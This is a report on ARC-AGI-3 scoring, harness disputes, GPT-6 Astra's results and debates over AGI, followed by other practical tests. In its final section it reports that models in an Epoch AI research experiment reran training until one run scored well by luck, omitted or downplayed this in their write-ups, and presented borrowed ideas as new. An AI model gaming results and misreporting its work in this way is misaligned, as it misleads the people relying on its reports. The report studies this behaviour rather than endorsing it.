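The score counts only actions in the game, so a model can think for an hour before pressing a key without affecting its score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* justifies this by describing intelligence as how efficiently a test-taker turns information from its surroundings into a working strategy. The number of actions is thus a simple, countable substitute for the experience term in Chollet's formula.

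Nothing in the calculation replaces the other term, prior knowledge, so the test depends on private, unusual games to keep that roughly equal.

The score also does not include the cost of each run, which ARC Prize publishes beside it. ARC Prize's policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run, but its published runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

### Is the scoring too harsh?

The system in the worked example finished four of the five levels, so a plain completion score would be 80%. Most of the drop to 36.7% comes from squaring the ratios and giving the unfinished last level the largest weight. In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 complained that the squaring lowers scores for below-human performance "for no reason".

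Without squaring, a system that took twice as many actions as a person would get half marks, which the designers think would blur the difference between nearly human play and clumsy play. With squaring, it gets a quarter, and a system that stumbles on the answer after ten times as many actions gets 1%. The designers weight later levels more heavily because a player can sometimes pass the first by luck, while the last requires everything the player has learned from the game.

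Each choice is reasonable, but together they make low scores hard to interpret. A system that finished every level of every game, using five times as many actions as people, would score 4%. A system that matched people on the first level of a five-level game and then got stuck would score 1/15, or 6.7%. Most people would say the first system had learned far more. Readers therefore also need to know how many levels a low-scoring system finished, which they can see in the game recordings that ARC Prize publishes.

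To save money, testers also stop a system on any level once it has used five times as many actions as a human. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores "negligible", because a system that finished so slowly would earn no more than 4% for that level anyway. But the rule may matter more than its makers think, because a system that doesn't finish a level can't go on to the next. Suppose a system needs 60 actions for a first level that takes people 10, but learns enough from it to match people on the other four. It would score 93.5% if the testers let it continue, and zero if they stopped it at 50 actions. The rule would therefore penalise systems that start slowly but learn well, though nobody has published how often this happens.

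### Which human?

The "human number of actions" for a level is the median among the people who finished it, so those who failed don't affect it. Suppose ten people try a level and four finish, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. When an even number of people finish, ARC Prize uses the higher, more lenient of the two middle results, so the standard here is 40.

At launch the standard was even stricter. It was the second-best result, which would be 30 actions in this example. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 14 April 2026. ARC Prize had noticed a level in which players could match the best result only if they made a lucky early choice. A system that needed 60 actions on the level above would have scored 25% under the old standard and scores 44% under the new one.

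An average person would still score well below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the published recordings that the average tester scored 48%, and momom2's rougher estimate was 40% to 80%. Average scores were also well below 100% on the earlier tests. The two people who checked the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, but 1,729 people recruited online for an independent study averaged 64% on a public set, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. The average on ARC-AGI-2 was 60%.

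At launch, ARC Prize set "Humans score 100%" beside a figure of 0.26% for AI, but the two figures measured different things. The human figure meant that at least one person could finish each game, while the AI figure also depended on speed. The comparison exaggerated an already large gap. Scored like the models, the average tester would have got about 50%, still more than 100 times the AI score.

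The strict standard makes more sense given ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which requires a system to learn as efficiently as humans do. That definition refers to what people can do when they succeed, and a person who gave up after six minutes isn't much of a guide to that. But for judging when a system overtakes the average person, the relevant score is roughly 50%, not 100%.

### Choosing tasks that people solve and AI fails

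momom2 called the contrast between the human and AI scores "basically p-hacking", a term for adjusting a study until it gives the wanted result. The human half of this charge is partly right. ARC Prize dropped or revised every game that fewer than two people could finish, so it could not have found anything other than that people can finish them all.

The results also depend on which kinds of task the test includes. ARC Prize looks for kinds that are easy for people and hard for AI, and when AI masters one, ARC Prize moves on to another. A test could do the reverse and ask for ten-digit numbers to be multiplied within a second. Computers would score 100% and people zero, but nobody would conclude that people lack general intelligence.

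The designers say the purpose of the series is to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, and that the gap moves as AI improves. They have little to learn from tasks that AI already does well. The results are useful for studying that gap, even though they don't measure AI's general ability.

A low score therefore shows that a system lacks some ability that people have, but not how much of human ability it lacks. A score of 1% on ARC-AGI-3 does not mean that a system is one hundredth of the way to AGI. For the same reason, a high score shows that this particular gap has closed, but the test's designers may still be able to find another.

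### What may a system bring with it?

A model needs a harness to play a game. The harness is the software that passes the model each screen, sends its moves back, and controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. A harness can also contain strategies, and this led to the longest argument about the test.

ARC Prize at first allowed only one plain harness in its official scores, with the same short prompt for every model and no extra tools, because it wanted to measure the model rather than the work of the people who had prepared it. To show how human preparation can inflate a score, it released a harness that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people had made.

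In a less extreme case, researchers at Duke University studied three of the public games and then built a harness around an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. On a version of another game, tr87, the model scored zero without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored zero either way. The harness evidently suited some games and not others, which is a good argument for keeping such help out of the official scores.

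ARC Prize also uses the Duke result to answer the objection that people see a picture while models receive each screen as text, a block of 4,096 squares. It argues that the format can't have been what held the model back, because the model could win tr87 from the same text. This is only partly convincing, because the Duke harness let the model write programs to examine the screens. Without those programs, the text may still have been harder to use than a picture, as it would be for a person.

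Critics replied that a ban on harnesses excludes ordinary progress. momom2 compared it to forbidding models to reason step by step on ARC-AGI-1. The designers expect good general ideas to end up inside the models anyway. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a technique that outsiders applied to models and later became part of OpenAI's o1. On this view, the ban only delays credit for an idea until a model can apply it unaided.

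OpenAI raised a more serious problem in July 2026. It found that the plain harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Since one screen takes at least 4,096 characters, the model could see at most about 42 screens.

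No human tester had to play with their earlier reasoning and moves erased. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them. OpenAI already used these general settings in its products, and unlike the Duke harness, they contained nothing about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores left out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

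ARC Prize explained in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it began reporting two kinds of score in September, each from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model keep its hidden reasoning and use its maker's method of summarising a long game. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should need only the Standard harness, which is also better for comparing companies. The Provider Adapter harness is closer to the conditions of the human testers, who could remember their earlier thinking.

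## What did it show when AI systems passed that test?

ARC Prize introduced its second harness, the Provider Adapter, when it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, on a test where no leading model had reached 1% in March. OpenAI's president took this as a sign that AGI had arrived, while ARC Prize said the results did not prove it. Which view is better supported depends partly on why the scores rose so quickly.

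### Eight months of scores

When the test came out, The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1%. szatkus1 (2026), in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, reposted ARC Prize's announcement of a new record of only 1.5% on 1 June. Most of the later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
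| 25 March | All leading models | Below 1% | Standard |
| 1 May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| 1 June | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| Early September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| Early September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
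| 13 October | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not given |
| 9 November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not given |
| 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 100% | Provider Adapter |

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, every result comes from one of the two harnesses, but the dated list doesn't show which. Faisal identifies the harness for GPT-6.2. The October and November scores from Google and Anthropic look much closer to Astra's results with the Provider Adapter than to its results with the Standard harness, so they may have come from the Provider Adapter, but this is only a guess. Opus 5's score may also be a little low because ARC Prize had time to test it at only one level of reasoning effort, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

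Many smaller and open models stayed far behind. In October and November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% on the games, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%. Several of these models did well on the older grid puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 2.55% on the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did only slightly better on the grid puzzles, at 83.9%, but scored 72.44% on the games. Different harnesses could account for part of that gap, but the rest must come from something that the games require and the grid puzzles do not.

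### What went wrong in May

The early failures were more informative than the scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recordings of the two models playing the public games. In the most common failure, a model noticed what a key did but not what it was for. In cd82, where the player uses a bucket and paint to copy a picture shown in the corner, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped. It never combined the two to copy the picture, and it scored zero.

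The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about combinations of keys, as the arcade game Breakout. In another game it correctly noticed that movements were mirrored, but then turned to theories about Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any theory, while Opus 4.7 quickly settled on wrong ones.

A model could even win a level with a wrong theory of how the game worked. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves on the theory that a click teleported its character. The next level required it to push shapes into matching places, but it kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered.

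ARC Prize had AI coding assistants compare each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person then checked the findings. ARC Prize had to run GPT-5.5 in a special mode because the normal test didn't return the model's reasoning.

Almost three months later, OpenAI discovered that the harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, which makes these failures harder to interpret. If the harness did the same to the models tested in May, they may have failed to connect two observations because their reasoning about the earlier one had been deleted. Mistaking a game for Breakout is harder to explain this way, although a model that has to reinterpret the game every turn also has more chances to misread it.

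### How Astra played

Astra's notes show that it could turn what it saw into rules. In a game called s5i5, it planned changes to two coloured mechanisms by writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In wa30, it recorded "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. Nobody had given Astra this shorthand. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but thought Astra's notes were unusually precise and compact. The Decoder had already reported in July that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

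In a separate experiment, ARC Prize also let Astra write and run programs, using a harness called PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra began with a program for finding its way. It later added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Astra was thus testing its theories, which the models in May had mostly failed to do. The human testers had no such tools, so this experiment provides little evidence about how Astra compares with people.

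With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, whose researchers had expected before the launch that a model able to finish a game would still need far more exploration than a person. Instead, leading models tended either to miss how a game worked or, once they understood it, to play about as efficiently as people do.

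The baseline is a higher standard than the average tester, who would score 48% by OpenAI's estimate. The company's article of 29 July, by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, gives that figure beside OpenAI's own scores on the public games and says only that it is based on ARC Prize's recordings. A low human score makes OpenAI's models look better by comparison, so it would be useful to have the calculation. If the estimate is about right, GPT-5.6 Sol was still below the average tester in July, even at the 38.3% it reached when OpenAI kept its reasoning, but Astra was above the average tester with either harness.

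Astra was much more expensive than a person. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Since people finished 42% of their attempts at the public games, a finished game cost around $35, about a tenth of Astra's cost per game. ARC Prize also estimated the cost of the electricity a tester's brain would use, at 0.067 cents a game. That figure is less useful for deciding whom to hire, because it leaves out wages.

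### Why memory made such a difference

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
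| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, a player who works out that a red square opens a door but doesn't write it in the notes has to discover it again. This wastes reasoning as well as moves, and the scoring rule penalizes wasted moves severely. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time, which is why the better scores also cost less.

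TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. TNW took this as evidence that the software mattered more than the reasoning. If "none" means that the model did no private reasoning, the Provider Adapter had no private reasoning to preserve in that run. Most of the gain from 35.2% to 96.7% must then have come from something else, probably a fuller record of earlier moves and screens.

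A related cause may explain why, with the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort, with a little private reasoning, than with none. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into notes, which survive, while a model that can reason a little in private writes less down and loses the rest. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, and it runs each test only once, so chance may also have played a part.

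### The harness dispute

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's score of 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and the other two from the Standard harness. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had changed two settings for Astra and that the changes did not specifically target the test. Many reports repeated the comparison without the footnote, and TNW later admitted that its own report was one of them.

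A forum user, intenex, quoted a line from OpenAI's scorecard estimating that Sol would reach about 30% with the harness Astra used. That estimate allows two fair comparisons.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gain from the newer model | 55 points | About 70 points |

Changing the harness added about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra, but changing to the newer model made a bigger difference. OpenAI misleadingly attributed both gains to the model. Comparing the two models on the same harness would still have shown an impressive gain, whichever harness was used.

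Using the Provider Adapter was legitimate. François Chollet had said in July that harnesses built to beat the test, or that contain knowledge of its format, were off limits. According to The Decoder, he accepted general settings that every customer could use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost. TNW objected that OpenAI sells a model, while the 99.9% score came from a model and its surrounding software together. This difference matters to developers who build their own software around the model. But most people use Astra through products that already keep its reasoning, so the higher score is closer to what they get.

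OpenAI also gave the media a figure of 98.6% before the launch, then published a higher one. Both figures match runs in ARC Prize's table, at maximum and high effort. OpenAI says it reports the best score at any effort level. Astra's six scores with the Provider Adapter were all above 96%, so reporting the best one made little difference.

### Better learning or more practice?

Keeping a model's memory explains a large part of the highest scores, but not why Astra scored eight times as much as Sol with the same Standard harness. Astra may have become better at learning new games, better at keeping notes, or better prepared for games of this kind.

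Models had already done much better with the help of software written by outsiders. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Retrodict that reached 99.9% on the public games on 19 July, six weeks before Astra. Another system, Tycho, reached 100% ten days later. Whenever Retrodict's model formed a theory about the rules, the software made it check the theory against everything recorded so far before it could make another move. This addresses the failures from May, since a theory about teleporting would have had to fit every earlier click.

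The makers of these systems reported their own scores, and only for the public games, which they could study. But the leaderboard requires general methods, and the results suggest that models available in July could already infer the rules when software made them check their theories. If so, Astra's advance was partly that it did this without being told to. It may also have become able to keep useful notes without the help of such software. OpenAI's announcement describes a new feature that lets Astra keep notes during long programming jobs, when the text no longer fits in its memory. If OpenAI trained Astra to use that feature well, the training would also have helped with the Standard harness. That would be a real improvement, but a more specific one than "better general learning" suggests.

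Practice on similar games is the least flattering explanation and the hardest to check. The 25 public games had been online since March, and by May people and models had played ARC-AGI-3 more than a million times. A developer could have trained a model on the public games, or on thousands of imitations. OpenAI's announcement credits advances in pre-training and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) but doesn't say whether Astra practised on games like these. Its footnote about not targeting the test applies to the two settings, not the training.

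Astra's low number of actions doesn't show whether it learned the games quickly or had already practised many similar ones, because the test doesn't measure what a player knew beforehand. Most of the private games work differently from the public ones, which somewhat limits the advantage of earlier practice. Astra would have needed practice on a wide range of games to benefit much, and a model that can apply such practice to new kinds of games has generalised to some extent.

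Leaks are another possibility. Companies agree not to keep the semi-private games that their models play, but ARC Prize accepts that some information may get out over time. It expects a gap between public and semi-private scores, and if the gap shrinks, it suspects that models have seen the semi-private games. This check stops working when scores approach 100%, because the gap then disappears whether or not anything leaked.

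The competition games are less likely to have leaked, since entries run offline and commercial models never see them. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on those games in December. ARC Prize described the team's winning entry in an earlier round, which closed on 30 June, as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python programs. So a high score doesn't require a leak or a very large model. However, Tufa Labs built its system for this competition, so its score is partly the team's achievement. The result also means that the official scores of small open models, mostly below 10%, are a poor measure of what those models can do with well-designed software.

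*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how much prior knowledge can raise a score. An agent running on GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games and wrote manuals for them. Google's much cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using those manuals. Gemini was not learning unfamiliar games, but a table of scores would show only that it did nearly as well as GPT-5.6.

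Other games provide some evidence of wider ability. OpenAI's July article mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. However, the game is a sequel, and there is plenty of writing about the original.

Astra's results in computer security suggest that old tests can overstate a model's ability. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have read about those weaknesses, so it made a second version using only weaknesses from the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on that version, though the newer weaknesses may simply have been harder. A similar comparison for ARC-AGI-3 would help show how much of Astra's score came from practice. It would use new kinds of game, written after Astra's release and tested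 on people to make sure they were as difficult as the originals.

### "The AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He said people looking back in a few years might date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to Astra. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Brockman pointed to the score on ARC-AGI-3 and to how quickly Astra could fill out forms and work through spreadsheets on a user's computer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI with chips, wrote that AGI had arrived.

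ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop said there was not enough evidence to use the term. ARC Prize's main reason was that the games are small and orderly. The same action always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal that a player can reach. Work outside the games often has neither feature.

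Neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test, so the AGI Society compared Astra with many definitions and tests that researchers had proposed. For several of these, nobody had tested Astra. It also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. For example, OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it.

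Critics differed about what was missing. Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten varied tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. They had said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. An advantage of this test is that they set the pass mark before Astra existed.

Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. If AGI means human-level ability, Astra doesn't have to do anything a person can't in order to qualify. The complaint about creativity is more serious, because the games have fixed solutions and give a player no reason to invent anything.

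Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would need far less reading and computing power. ARC-AGI-3 results can't settle this objection, because the test counts the moves a system makes in a game but not what the system read beforehand. Chollet's own formula for efficiency divides by prior knowledge as well as experience, so Astra's efficiency by that formula remains unknown.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra could not. He also thought that the word "general" probably ruled out any single test for AGI. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, didn't believe that Astra had reached AGI, because she thought no definition was stable enough for anyone to judge whether it had.

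intenex took the opposite view. If better memory was all that a model needed for a nearly perfect score, then the model and its software together were "effectively AGI" in the sense of passing the most familiar tests of it. This is reasonable as a reply to people who want to discount the Provider Adapter. But it makes a few tests into the definition of AGI, and the makers of the test in question had rejected that.

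### Did the goalposts move?

In March, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that ARC Prize had described ARC-AGI-3 in those terms. When an AI system scored nearly perfectly six months later, the foundation declined to say that AGI had arrived, and its critics could cite the earlier description against it.

ARC Prize's more careful statements are consistent with what it did. The Decoder reported that the team wrote in its preview of the test, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI", referring to the gap between people and AI. This means that a system that fails the test is not an AGI, but not that a system that passes is one. ARC Prize says it also made clear at the launch that a top score would not prove that a system was an AGI. Chollet had told Fast Company that rapid gains would represent real progress towards AGI, and ARC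 Prize described Astra's result as progress.

The foundation's definition has become more demanding, however. An earlier ARC Prize page defined AGI as a system that "can match the learning efficiency of humans". The article on Astra defines it as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Someone could argue that Astra met the earlier definition by needing fewer moves than people did, but it plainly hasn't shown that it can acquire any skill a human can. The new wording may only spell out what the earlier wording assumed, but the change matters a lot when a system does very well on one kind of task.

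Part of the gap remained in September on ARC Prize's stricter measure, the score with the Standard harness. This remaining gap is a weaker argument than the one about breadth, because ARC Prize's human testers kept their memories throughout.

The charge of moving goalposts is therefore partly fair as a criticism of the publicity. It has little force against the method, because designers who are looking for remaining gaps have to move on when one closes. This also means that no score can show that AI has reached AGI. The series could provide evidence of AGI only if its designers kept looking for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, and stopped finding any. If Walsh is right about eight-year-olds, many such tasks remain.

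The next test may depart from that method. In September, ARC Prize had not announced a successor, but it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Members of the public could finish the games in ARC-AGI-3 without special training, but very few of them could improve an AI model. A system that failed such a test might be worse only than a small group of experts, so its failure would no longer show a gap between AI and ordinary people. If ARC Prize cited that failure as a reason not to call the system AGI, the charge of moving the goalposts would be much harder to answer.

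## What do other practical tests show about unfamiliar work?

ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI mainly because the games in ARC Prize's test are small and orderly. Other tests take place in conversations, kitchens, universities and paid work, which are messier. But developers can prepare a system for some of these tests too, so passing one isn't always evidence of ability outside the training domain.

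### Five older proposals

In the imitation game, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. The judge may ask anything, so a judge who wanted to test ability outside the training domain could invent a card game, explain the rules and start playing. However, the judge doesn't have to do that, and a machine can pass the test with small talk alone.

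Language models are also close to ideally prepared for the Turing test, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked to a person and a model for five minutes and then decided which was human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had been told to play a particular character, and about half as often when it had not. Turing expected a good player to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because quick and perfect answers would give it away. A test that rewards a machine for hiding its abilities is a poor way to measure them. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. The AGI Society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for this test, and none from Astra.

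The coffee test is harder to prepare for, because the machine has to find the mugs in a house it has never entered and work a coffee maker it may never have seen. Practice in enough other kitchens would still help. More recent evidence comes from RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, against 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. thezvi's blog post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model improved even at robot tasks "on which it has never explicitly been trained" and beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots.

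If that is right, ability has carried over to a new kind of task, which few other results in 2026 show. But the word "explicitly" matters, because the training data may include a good deal of robot-control code that nobody put there for this purpose.

Real robots do best where little changes from day to day. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The 12% success rate for household tasks in Stanford's AI Index came from different robots doing different work, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. But working in a stranger's kitchen is much more like those household tasks than like sorting parts on a production line.

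In Ben Goertzel's robot student test, a machine has to enrol at a university, take the same classes as everyone else and earn a degree. When Goertzel proposed the test, a machine could have passed only by learning several subjects from its teachers. Language models are now trained on the textbooks for most undergraduate courses, so one could pass many exams without learning anything in class. The test would measure learning again if the university taught something invented after the model's training ended and examined the model before and after the course.

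The research group Epoch AI runs a similar test with the board game Earthborne Rangers. A model plays eight practice games and then two that count, and its score is the better of those two. Epoch titled its first analysis "AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice". Since GPT-6 Astra was released, leading models have scored higher on average than the median person and have occasionally matched the best people. These higher scores don't show that the newer models learn from the practice games, because the models could have played better from the start.

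Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published their ten tasks at the end of 2024 as the terms of a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. One is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it, which clearly requires ability outside the training domain. Six others involve new work of a familiar kind, such as following the plot of an unseen film, writing a legal brief without inventing cases, or turning published proofs into a form a computer can check. The remaining three require books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

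The pass mark is eight out of ten, so a system that failed all three prize-level tasks would fail the test. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, which seems right, since hardly any human could pass. Yet a system could reach eight without being able to learn a new video game. Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by turning to this list after helping to write the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published. This complaint is weaker, because the list predates the definition.

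AI has made the most progress on the proofs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check. The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, although commercial games are far more complicated.

Nils Nilsson's employment test comes closest to measuring what buyers of AI want to know. A developer could in principle train a system for one job after another, so Nilsson asked for a single machine that people could teach. Leading models fall short even in office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

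### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a partial employment test on a much larger scale. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to data analysis, which together took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours, the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the AI succeeds if its work is at least as good.

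When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* gives 1.7% for GPT-5, which scored 57% on Hendrycks's test of general intelligence that same month. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16%. The first published figure, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the test. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, which would be 38 successes out of 240. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

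Astra had scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 two months earlier, so the abilities it uses to master unfamiliar games are not enough for most freelance work.

Some of the increase since 2025 came from better equipment. In the July round, agents had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics chip. A second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety allowed $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. These conditions are reasonable for finding out what AI can do, but they mean the rise from 2.5% reflects both the models and the software. Anthropic's November comparison is better evidence about the models, since Fable 5.2 did about twice as well as the other two.

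In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface detail. In another project, Fable 5 made a much better engagement ring than earlier AI models had, though the prongs still looked unprofessional.

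The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent that opened and inspected the files. The center adjusted the agent until its verdicts on older models matched the success rate found by the human judges, then used it to judge two newer models.

| Model | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, used for the adjustment | 3.3% | About 3% |
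| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but greatly overrated the new ones. To catch the bathroom fake, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the shapes, and current agents are weak at that kind of computer use.

Each project is new, but animation, product design and data analysis are established trades with plenty of tutorials online. Most of the projects are therefore new instances or combinations of known tasks. A developer could raise a model's score just by training it to use Blender, a popular 3D program. The projects are also self-contained, which leaves out much of what makes a job unpredictable, such as a client who changes the brief halfway through.

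### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that controlled for familiarity much more carefully. Epoch chose a recent paper in which human researchers introduced a way for a trained model to improve by teaching itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and asked it to invent a method that would improve on a strong existing one by as much as the human method did.

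Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch accounted for the slowdown and counted only the legitimate part of the method. Epoch calculated 2% for Fable 5, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

Both models had reported more than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new, so anyone using such research would have to check all of it.

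GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch was finishing the study, had probably been trained on the paper. Astra scored highest among the models by partly rebuilding the human method, though its output didn't mention this, and it still didn't match the original. Models given the paper's text also fell short. So the difficulty lay partly in carrying out the idea, not only in thinking of it.

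The comparison is a little unfair to the models because Epoch picked a human method that had worked well enough to publish. Most research ideas fail, and a typical researcher with the same budget and no internet might also have come up with nothing. Epoch also used only one method, and the results could differ for another. A fairer comparison would give the same brief to several human teams who hadn't read the paper, but that would be expensive.

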